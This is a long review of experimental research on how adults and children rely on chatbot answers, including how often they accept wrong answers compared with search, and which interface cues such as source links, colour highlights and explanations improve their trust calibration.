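The evidence that chatbots reduce effort is stronger. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 German university students (average age 22) to use either Google or ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5). In spring 2023, the students spent 20 minutes researching whether a fictitious friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They then rated the mental load of the task and wrote their advice without notes.

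| Average score | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Load from the way the information was presented (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Load from the difficulty of the material (1–7) | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Effort that went into learning (1–7) | 4.79 | 3.14 |
| Relevant points in the written advice (0–7) | 1.87 | 1.20 |

Students who used ChatGPT found the task easier but gave fewer reasons for their advice. Stadler and colleagues call this lower-quality reasoning, which is a little strong, because they counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, regardless of how well the student explained them. The researchers planted no errors and didn't measure trust, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT users were more easily misled.

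The two groups also reached similar conclusions. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen and 9 advised against it. Of the 47 Google users, 24 recommended it and 15 advised against it. If a single answer hid disagreement completely, the ChatGPT users' conclusions should have been much more uniform than the Google users', but the researchers detected no such difference. With 91 participants, though, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

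Melumad and Yun's seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, support the finding on learning. In most of them, participants learned about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, with either Google or a chatbot like ChatGPT (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). They could search or chat for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend. Those who had used a chatbot put less effort into the advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found it less helpful.

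Three of the experiments help explain why. In one, people learned less from ChatGPT than from Google even though the results contained the same facts, so the chatbot's answers weren't simply less informative. In another, everyone used Google, but people who read an AI summary developed shallower knowledge than those who used the ordinary links. This suggests that the cause is the ready-made summary rather than the chat interface. In the third, a chatbot provided web links with its answers, but people had little interest in reading the sources once they had a summary.

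Melumad measured what people learned, not whether they accepted errors, and does not object to using AI for quick factual questions. The chatbot users also felt that they learned less, so the ease of using it did not entirely mislead them. Shallow knowledge could still make calibration worse later, because someone who remembers little about a topic will find it harder to notice mistakes.

### Do chatbot users accept more errors?

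In an experiment with physics problems, chatbot users did worse than search users and approved many wrong answers. *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which 39 university students with a background in science or engineering had 30 minutes to work on four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a high school competition. Twenty-seven students (average age 22.6) used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the other 12 (average age 23.6) used Google.

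The ChatGPT users averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the Google users averaged 1.83. Both scores are so low that the problems were clearly too hard, as the researchers acknowledge. They also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning students at random, and nine of the 12 Google users took part online, while all the ChatGPT users did so in person. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence about the tools.

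The students' ratings of ChatGPT's answers are more informative. The researchers planted no errors, but they had chosen problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly, and physicists judged only about 22% of its answers correct. The students approved 47%. Krupp and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 57% and describe it as over half of all the answers. That can't be right, because the students approved fewer than half of the answers in total. The other figures in the paper show what the 57% means:

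- In every 100 answers, about 22 were right, and students approved 20 of them.
- About 78 were wrong, and students approved 27 of them.
- The 27 wrong answers make up 57% of the 47 that students approved.

The over-reliance rate was therefore about 35% (27 out of 78), and discernment was about 56 points, far better than chance. The students still approved more wrong answers than right ones because ChatGPT was wrong so often. Nobody collected similar ratings from the Google users, so we can't tell whether they would have been more discerning.

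The ChatGPT users put less thought into their questions than the Google users. They pasted in the problem unchanged 84 times, while the Google users did so three times and mostly looked for formulas or calculations.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment for Microsoft Research, described in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). They randomly assigned 90 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to use either a Bing-based search engine or an AI tool based on GPT-3.5. The AI tool answered one question at a time and couldn't hold a conversation. For each of five pairs of cars, participants had to choose the one with more cargo space for its length.

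The researchers used GPT-3.5's own errors rather than writing false answers. In the last pair, they included a car that GPT-3.5 often got wrong because it tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
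| Average number of searches per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |

People using the AI tool needed half as much time as people using search, with no detectable loss of accuracy when the tool was right. When it made a mistake, more than half of its users chose the wrong car. They didn't seem to notice the mistake, since they rated the tool's results as reliable as search users rated theirs.

Records of what people typed show that 30 of the 51 people using the AI tool asked only one question about the last pair. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer and 7 a right one, and all 30 followed the answer they got. The 11 people who asked four or more questions chose correctly because their questions produced right answers, not because they had spotted a false one. Nobody who saw the suspiciously small cargo figure asked about it again.

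This is clear evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that search users are better at rejecting errors. They probably did well because the pages they found gave the right measurements. To test whether they were better at spotting errors, the researchers would have had to show them the same wrong figure on a web page. The experiment does show that people can do worse by switching to a less accurate tool.

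Yazan and colleagues summarise two studies that address this question a little more directly. Si and colleagues found that people checked claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's help as by reading Wikipedia passages, and faster, but were less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Kim and colleagues asked people medical questions and let them consult other sources. Those who also had an AI's answer checked less and scored lower than those without AI. The lower scores partly depend on how often the AI was wrong. The difference in checking is more direct evidence that already having an answer makes people less likely to look for another, although it is self-reported.

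### Colouring the doubtful numbers

The people who accepted the wrong cargo figure could have asked again but saw no reason to. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would give people a reason to ask again. They recruited 120 more US workers, who all used an AI tool, this time based on GPT-3. A language model gives each possible next word or number a probability, and the researchers could see these probabilities for GPT-3, an older model. They coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less. For some participants, they also coloured measurements with higher probabilities green.

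Accuracy was high in every group when the tool was right. On the third and last pair of cars, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

The colours seem to have improved calibration by making people check more selectively, not just more suspicious overall. Among people with colours who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 out of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 out of 31 did so when it was wrong. Among similar people without colours, 2 out of 19 followed up in each case.

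The experiment's design favoured the colour warning in two ways. The tool had marked all its mistakes as uncertain, whereas a model can also give a high probability to a wrong number. The researchers had also given the tool the right measurements for every question after the first one about the last pair of cars, so anyone who asked again could get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

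### Putting web search beside the chatbot

In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants could ask questions only of the tool that had misled them. Yazan and colleagues let their 199 participants, adults with an average age of 46, look beyond the chatbot's answers. A button beside each answer opened Google's results without an AI summary, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

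Easy access to search didn't make everyone check. In the browsing logs, most participants opened non-AI pages either for every question or for none, and a wrong answer from the chatbot didn't detectably change this. Participants were much less likely to open these pages if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot.

Participants described their checking as more selective than the pages they opened suggest. Afterwards, 115 gave answers suggesting that they checked only in certain circumstances, often when something sounded wrong, but only 54 had opened non-AI pages for some questions and not for others. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because some people may have checked with another AI tool or decided that every question needed checking.

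Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate, probably in part because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the search results. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer. For example, one question asked which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, which was also the answer on a Wikipedia page. Anyone who checked that page would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Checking would probably have helped more on ordinary questions, where most pages are right.

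Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using one AI to check another. However, participants were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than they usually did. Those who consult several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for some other reason.

People rarely used the chatbot's own links to check its answers. Those links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened, which fits what Melumad found when a chatbot added links to its answers.

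The experiment can't show whether the chatbot reduced checking, because it had no group that used search alone. It may also understate over-reliance. The researchers removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, and most people who read the introduction dropped out, probably because they had to install software that tracked their browsing.

### Whether a warm tone makes people agree

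Yazan and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on a friendly chatbot. Each participant saw either neutral answers or warm ones with the same factual content. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (p = .030). When it was right, they were also nearly twice as high (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but the two effects are almost the same size, and only the first happened to pass the usual cutoff of .05.

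A better reading is that warmth may make people more willing to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. That would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance by similar amounts, leaving discernment much the same. This is uncertain, because the effect on agreement across all questions wasn't statistically significant (p = .077), and warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy. The chatbots also differed fairly little in how warm they seemed, with participants rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

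### Comparing chatbots with real searching

Most searching doesn't involve opening several pages and weighing them against each other, though people who worry about single answers often compare chatbots with searching of that kind. In the Pew data, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits even when there was no AI summary, and the eye-tracking experiments found that a page's place in the list influences which one people choose. The children in Ofcom's interviews generally accepted ordinary search results as readily as AI answers.

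Search users can also do well without comparing anything. Many of those in Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment found a page that listed both cars' measurements, and more than 90% chose correctly. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, published by the German research institute NIM, describes an experiment in which 1,503 people in the US used either ChatGPT or Google to choose between three smartphones or three theme parks. Yazan and colleagues report that the ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites but performed no worse.

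Searching more can mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to get unreliable results.

The experiments on learning probably overstate how much chatbots reduce comparison and checking, because their search groups had to search properly. The students in Stadler and colleagues' experiment had to spend 20 minutes researching sunscreen, and few pupils would spend that long on a homework question. Someone who would otherwise have copied a sentence from the first search result loses little comparison by asking a chatbot instead.

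Still, the worry that getting one answer reduces comparison and checking has some support. Kim and colleagues found that people who had an AI's answer checked less than people who were free to search as little as they liked. Even search users who open only one page have usually seen the names of several sites first, while chatbot users may see none.

The effect of getting a single answer depends on what the pupil would have done without it. A chatbot probably leads to less checking and shallower learning for a pupil who would otherwise have read three pages. If the pupil would have stopped at the first page, the effect depends mainly on whether the chatbot is right more often than that page. All the experiments that report ages tested university students or other adults, so they can't show how many teenagers would have compared sources.

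## How children and adolescents respond when a chatbot is wrong

The few studies of school-age children only partly support the common assumption that a chatbot's mistakes mislead young people more than adults, and experiments on adults can't test it. Six-year-olds quickly lose trust in a machine once they find out that it keeps getting things wrong. Noticing a poor answer when nobody points it out is much harder, and a group of French 14- and 15-year-olds seem to have been bad at it.

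### Mistakes that somebody points out

Psychologists use the term selective trust for children's tendency to believe some sources and not others. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child hears two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. From about the age of four, children who then need the name of a new object tend to believe the person who was right before.

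Even preschoolers judge machines by their past accuracy. *Living in a digital ecology* (2025) reports that 3- and 4-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that hadn't, but generally trusted people whether or not they had been accurate. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 and found that they trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person.

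*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiment for comparing children with adults. In the United States, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults with an average age of 34 played an online word game. Their partner, shown on video, was either a woman or a small humanoid robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object before the player chose one. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After every round, players learned whether they and the partner had been right.

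After a mistake, the partner admitted it, admitted it and apologised, or gloated that it had given the wrong answer on purpose. There were two kinds of partner, so the game had six versions, and the table shows the range across them.

| Share of players who followed the partner | Children aged 4–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| After one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two mistakes | 7–43% | 39–64% |
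| After three mistakes | 11–25% | 32–46% |

By the last round, the children had largely stopped following the partner, given that guessing alone would have led them to agree with it a third of the time. The 6- and 7-year-olds lost more trust than the adults. Once the partner started making mistakes, the share of rounds in which they followed it fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 points for adults. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

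Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the adults may have expected the partner to start getting answers right, because they knew from experience that people are rarely wrong every time. The adults also played unsupervised, while an experimenter guided the children through the game. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if children simply trusted machines more than adults do.

The older children were more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a person who gave the same apology. Children might be similarly forgiving of chatbots, which often apologise when a user corrects them, though an apology doesn't make the next answer any more likely to be right.

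Flanagan and colleagues showed that children can act on a mistake they know about, but the game also alerted players to mistakes. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the year a treaty was signed while doing homework gets no alert if the answer is wrong, and has to find the mistake before acting on it.

### What changes with age

As children get older, they become better at matching the source to the question. In *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?*, Streble, Gregg and colleagues (2020) found that older children were more likely to trust a voice-activated device for lasting facts and a person for personal information. Younger children showed no preference between the two for facts, and they trusted the device more for personal information, though it was the less suitable source. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between robots with different mental abilities. For factual questions, they began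 to prefer the robot that could think over the one that could feel at about seven and a half, and this preference grew stronger with age.

Children who are wary of machines aren't always well calibrated. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* describes an experiment in which Chinese children aged 5 to 8 heard a teacher and a voice assistant give different answers to factual questions. They overwhelmingly believed the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. The children relied too little on the assistant because of who was speaking, not because the assistant had made a mistake.

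Children may trust information from machines more as they get older. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hoehl and colleagues, which found that older children are less prone to treating machines as human but more likely to trust the information they provide. If so, social presence can't be the only reason young people believe chatbots. Being able to look things up themselves also gives children a reason to trust the internet. *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025) describes a study by Tong and colleagues in which children preferred what they had found online themselves to what an adult had found there and passed on, and their trust in their own findings increased with age.

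Vahedian Movahed and Martin's study is one of the few to include both young children and adolescents. In spring 2023, 63 pupils in grades 1 and 6 to 8 at a US school spent a few minutes with a chatbot that discussed astronomy, dinosaurs or sneakers. Most trusted it, and some tested it first with questions they could already answer. Shandra (a pseudonym), a seventh grader, asked how big a T. rex was. The chatbot answered her dinosaur questions correctly, and she concluded that she could rely on it.

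Shandra's test is better than judging a chatbot by its tone, because it depends on accuracy. But the facts a 12-year-old already knows tend to be well documented, and chatbots are most likely to get those right. She would learn little from the test about how the chatbot handles obscure questions, which is where she would most need to know.

### Vague answers to science questions

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether French pupils could spot poor answers without help. The 63 pupils, aged 14 and 15, each had an hour to work through six science problems with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers wanted to know whether pupils noticed when an answer was too vague or superficial to explain the problem, and they didn't plant any errors.

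Each problem came with a suggested prompt to type into ChatGPT, which was either precise or deliberately poor. For a problem about puddles drying, for instance, a poor prompt might be "What is evaporation?", while a good one would describe the puddles and ask why one dried faster. Pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own.

| Prompt used | Share of ChatGPT's answers that explained the problem well |
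|---|---|
| Good suggestion | 84.4% |
| Pupil's own | 38.9% |
| Poor suggestion | 31.1% |

Pupils couldn't reliably tell good suggestions from poor ones, and they used 76% of the suggestions they had called poor. This probably did them little harm, since their own prompts worked only slightly better.

Pupils then rated each answer from 1 (no useful information) to 3 (the information they needed). They gave a 2 or 3 to 71.4% of the answers the researchers considered poor and 75.9% of those considered good. Abdelghani and colleagues count both ratings as acceptance, so discernment, the difference between these two percentages, was only 4.5 percentage points.

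But a rating of 2 meant "general/incomplete", which accurately describes a vague answer. A pupil who gave every vague answer a 2 and every good one a 3 would have judged them all correctly but still scored zero for discernment. The reported percentages don't show how many pupils did this, so they may make pupils' judgment look worse than it was.

The scoring can't explain everything, though, because pupils also rated about a quarter of the good answers as having no useful information, nearly as large a share as for the poor ones. The researchers describe the pattern as over-reliance, but the pupils seem to have had trouble recognising good answers as well as poor ones.

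The 63 pupils asked only 22 follow-up questions across 378 attempts at a problem, and 49 of them never asked one. Some may have thought the first answer was good enough. Others may have been short of time, with about ten minutes per problem, or slow at typing, which the researchers didn't measure. The pupils wrote a clear and accurate explanation for about half the problems.

Pupils who were more confident about a topic beforehand tended to be worse at telling good answers from poor ones, as did pupils with a more positive attitude to AI. However, the researchers only asked pupils how confident they were in their knowledge and didn't test it, so real knowledge might have helped.

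The findings apply only loosely to false answers. A false answer can be detailed and complete, so a pupil who had learned to spot vagueness could still miss the error. The study also included no search group and no adults, who might have done just as badly with the same answers.

### What children mean by a trustworthy chatbot

Ozturk and colleagues asked 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 to build their own chatbots. The learners chose each bot's purpose, personality and rules, and adjusted sliders with three levels. A low setting on the confidence slider produced phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and a high one produced flat assertions. The transparency slider controlled how openly the bot explained its limits.

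| | Aged 8–9 | Aged 10–13 | Aged 14–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 76 | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbots compared | 44 | 58 | 17 |
| Average confidence setting (1–3) | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Average transparency setting (1–3) | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Setting | Three-week summer programme | Two-day camp | Six-week online course |

Learners aged 10 to 13 chose more confident bots, while those aged 14 to 18 chose more transparent ones. Younger children may take a confident tone as a sign of reliability, while older ones expect a trustworthy source to admit its limits.

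The groups were small, so the difference between ages is a hypothesis about development that still needs testing. The researchers treated each chatbot, rather than each child, as a separate case, and 24 children made the 58 bots in the middle group. Bots made by the same child probably resemble each other, so the comparison contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The age groups also took different kinds of courses. The oldest group had six weeks to think about what makes a chatbot trustworthy and the middle group had two days, so teaching could explain the difference.

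Of the 34 hobby chatbots made by 10- to 13-year-olds, five were designed to give incorrect answers and five gave nonsense or went off topic. One child considered both of their bots trustworthy, including the one designed to be wrong, because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". The paper says some children held this view, but it quotes only one.

The child wasn't necessarily confused, because people often call a machine trustworthy when they mean that it works as intended. Someone who has built a bot to tell lies is also unlikely to believe them. Judging ChatGPT by the same standard would be a problem, because it can answer every question promptly and clearly, as a pupil expects, and still give her the wrong date.

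Another child turned up the confidence of a bot designed to be wrong, as part of the joke, but chose a medium setting for a study bot so that it would accept correction. Jokes can't explain the whole age difference, though, because the gap was wider among academic chatbots (2.69 compared with 2.13).

The workshop may also have misled children into thinking that clear instructions prevent false answers. An ordinary chatbot can give a false answer even to a clear question. In the workshop, when a child's instructions were unclear or too general, the software secretly replaced some of the bot's replies with fluent false ones, and it stopped once the instructions improved. One child added a rule telling the bot to double-check its information and said that this "helped a lot". It may have helped partly because the software had stopped inserting errors. Many of the Shanghai pupils interviewed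 by Qiu and colleagues already blamed themselves for a chatbot's mistakes, and an exercise like this could encourage such self-blame.

The main results cover how children designed their bots and what they said about trust. They don't include how many of the planted errors the children noticed, so they don't directly show how often children accept false answers.

### Pupils who didn't notice they had learned less

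Pupils can misjudge both a chatbot's answers and their own understanding. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey in autumn 2023. Students who had practised maths with a ChatGPT-style tool based on GPT-4 scored 17% lower when they took an exam without it than those who had practised with only their books and notes.

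Bastani and colleagues surveyed students straight after each exam, asking how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the ChatGPT-style tool didn't give detectably lower ratings than the others, even though they had done worse. Students who had used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had used books, but thought they had done better.

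A pupil who relies on feeling that she has understood may therefore see no reason to check an answer or ask another question. The adults in Melumad's experiments did sense that they had learned less from a chatbot than from Google. Age might explain the difference, but so might the tasks, since the adults wrote advice and the students solved maths problems.

### What adult results can and can't tell us about minors

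Estonian students accepted 52.1% of a chatbot's wrong answers in a study mainly relevant to teaching, but that figure alone can't show whether they would have accepted fewer from a search engine. The most direct test would randomly assign minors to a chatbot or a search engine, plant the same errors in both, and compare how many each group accepted. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, though an older or less prominent one may exist.

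Until someone runs that experiment, it's reasonable to infer from adults' behavior that minors will often accept plausible errors about unfamiliar subjects. The adults who accepted a wrong cargo figure in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment had no other figure to compare it with. A 13-year-old would have been in the same position, as would a highly educated adult who didn't know the correct figure.

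Yazan and colleagues found that adults who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, and it's also reasonable to expect this of teenagers. This doesn't mean that teenagers trust chatbots more than adults do.

The claim that chatbots mislead young people more because of their age is much harder to support, because age and subject knowledge usually go together. Suppose that adults know enough about 60% of topics to have a good chance of spotting an error, while pupils know enough about only 30%. On an encyclopedia page, both groups miss 20% of the errors on topics they know and 90% on topics they don't. Suppose also that a chat format raises the first figure to 40% for both groups but leaves the second unchanged.

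| Errors accepted | Encyclopedia page | Chatbot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Pupils | 69% | 75% | 6 points |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the pupils accept more errors than the adults in both formats, even though they are as good at judging a topic they know. Switching to a chatbot harms the pupils less than the adults because the pupils were already missing most of the errors. With different assumptions, it could harm the pupils more. But the example shows that pupils can accept more errors than adults without being more affected by the chatbot.

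To separate age from knowledge, researchers could test what people know beforehand and compare pupils with adults who know the same amount, or they could use invented facts that nobody knows. Flanagan and colleagues' game came close to the second method because it used made-up words. The 6- and 7-year-olds therefore had no disadvantage in knowledge, and they adjusted to the mistakes at least as well as the adults.

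Age could still matter in other ways. Children may get better at monitoring their own understanding as they grow up, and the French pupils who reported doing more to manage their own learning were somewhat better at recognising a good prompt. Adolescents also use chatbots under different pressures, such as homework due the next day on a subject they didn't choose. Results from university students are therefore a better guide to 17-year-olds than to 11-year-olds, whose knowledge and circumstances differ more from those of university students.

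## Which interface cues improve trust calibration

A company can add a source link or a warning to every chatbot answer overnight, whereas teaching millions of pupils to check answers takes years. But each cue must lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than it lowers acceptance of right ones, a test that Leo's lesson would have failed.

### Links, colours and ratings in AI search

The largest experiment on these cues measured trust but not discernment. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Every group read the same answers, all written by Google's AI. One group saw them laid out as ordinary search results and was told, falsely, that AI hadn't produced them. The other groups knew the answers came from AI, and most of these groups also saw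 an extra cue.

Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each group with people who saw a plain AI answer.

| What participants saw | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to share |
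|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlights | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer after a text on how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these effects are small on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the evidence for this is weak. To check their results, they repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random in the data and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. This happened 27% of the time for trust in ordinary search. The results for sharing and for reference links are better supported, because it happened only 2% to 5% of the time.

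Reference links raised trust about as much when one of them was bad. For seven of the nine queries, some of the answers had a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these answers only 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants probably never discovered the bad link, since people in the links group made only about one extra click for every three answers. Links can therefore make an answer look better supported than it is. The result doesn't show that links make people believe more false answers, because the text was the same whether or not the link worked.

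The coloured highlights imitated a feature of Google's chatbot. Green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content on the web, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or nothing relevant. Participants saw both colours on some answers and only orange on others, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. Li and Aral say that highlighting lowered trust whether the AI's confidence was high or low, but their experiment can't show this because nobody saw green on its own.

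If each version appeared about half the time, the figures imply that answers with both colours earned almost exactly as much trust as plain ones, and that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point. The drop may have been an improvement, because Li and Aral had put orange on claims that other web pages contradicted, and a good warning should make people doubt such claims. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted the orange sentence or the text around it.

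Other users' ratings are a worse cue. In the experiment, some answers carried a line saying that between 65% and 95% of users had found the information helpful, and others carried a figure between 5% and 35%. People trusted the answers with low figures 0.21 points less, although the figures were random and therefore unrelated to accuracy.

### Why trust ratings can't settle the question

A fall in trust is an improvement only if the answer is wrong, so researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Li and Aral noticed errors in two of their nine answers. One, about fighting inflation, recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The other gave too narrow an age range for a booster vaccine.

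Reference links detectably raised trust in the faulty inflation answer, even though one of them pointed to the mistake. Highlighting lowered trust in both faulty answers, but also in the answers on tax, healthcare and climate change. Two faulty answers are too few to measure how well people tell faulty answers from accurate ones, and Li and Aral didn't set out to measure this.

Trust ratings can move in the opposite direction to behaviour. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), adding source links to wrong answers led people to rate the answers as better justified (3.90 out of 7, compared with 2.81 without links) but agree with them less often. Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust is therefore compatible with links improving calibration.

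### Sources help more than explanations

Kim and colleagues' experiment is the best test of whether sources and explanations improve trust calibration because it measured agreement with both right and wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither.

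| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

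Links improved trust calibration. People who saw them agreed with right answers a little more often and with wrong answers 10 percentage points less often, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, with no statistically significant difference between the two effects. They also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question they would like to ask. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation or links, 65% wrote one, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

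Links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people open links. Even participants who opened a link got most of these questions wrong, though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links might instead do harm by making an answer look better supported.

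In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources more often (64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment). People seem to check more when a researcher is listening, which is another reason to be wary of what pupils say in interviews about their checking.

Whether a chatbot should give an explanation as well as links depends on how often it is right. Adding an explanation to the links raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. The two effects cancel out for a chatbot that is right 57% of the time, since 0.57 × 6.5 roughly equals 0.43 × 8.7. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would raise their overall accuracy by about 5 points.

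So the design that helps people get the most answers right may not be the best for helping them spot wrong ones. A company that wants its users to do well on ordinary questions has good reason to include explanations, and pupils need them to learn. But explanations can also make users less likely to notice when the chatbot is wrong, which happens on a few questions.

### Contradictions and shorter answers

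An explanation sometimes contains a contradiction that reveals its mistake, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation. Most people therefore still accepted an answer that the next few sentences disproved. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference between 70% and 83% could also come from the questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have led people to reject right answers.

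Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment in which such highlighting reduced over-reliance. It applies the idea to an AI data-analysis tool, with errors planted in four of the tool's statements. The researchers predicted that people who saw citations with highlighted inconsistencies would rate these statements as less accurate. A good cue should also preserve trust in correct statements, but highlighting could make people doubt those too.

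Shorter answers might also help by making the argument easier to follow. Trust calibration has plenty of room to improve. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied people learning science and technical subjects online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Stevens News reports that the learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, although they had an incentive to do so and could look things up. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

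The same team then tested a less wordy chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). It made learners better at detecting errors that involved faulty logic, but it didn't lead them to use other resources more. That makes sense, since readers can spot faulty logic in the answer itself but usually need outside knowledge to spot a wrong date.

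However, an answer can be too short to check easily. Cutting Theta's answer about Brazil to one sentence would have removed the two population figures that disproved it. An answer is probably easiest to check when it is short but includes the facts it depends on.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Li, Song and colleagues also tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in words, and found that learners adopted incorrect answers less often when it sounded unsure. Ozturk and colleagues, whose pupils built their own chatbots, cite this result as evidence about how certainty affects children's trust, but two details of the original study make it weaker evidence about pupils than the citation suggests.

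The learners were probably adults, since Li (2025) describes the people studied as adult learners in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, a doctoral dissertation on the same line of research. The result may well hold for children, but the study isn't direct evidence about them.

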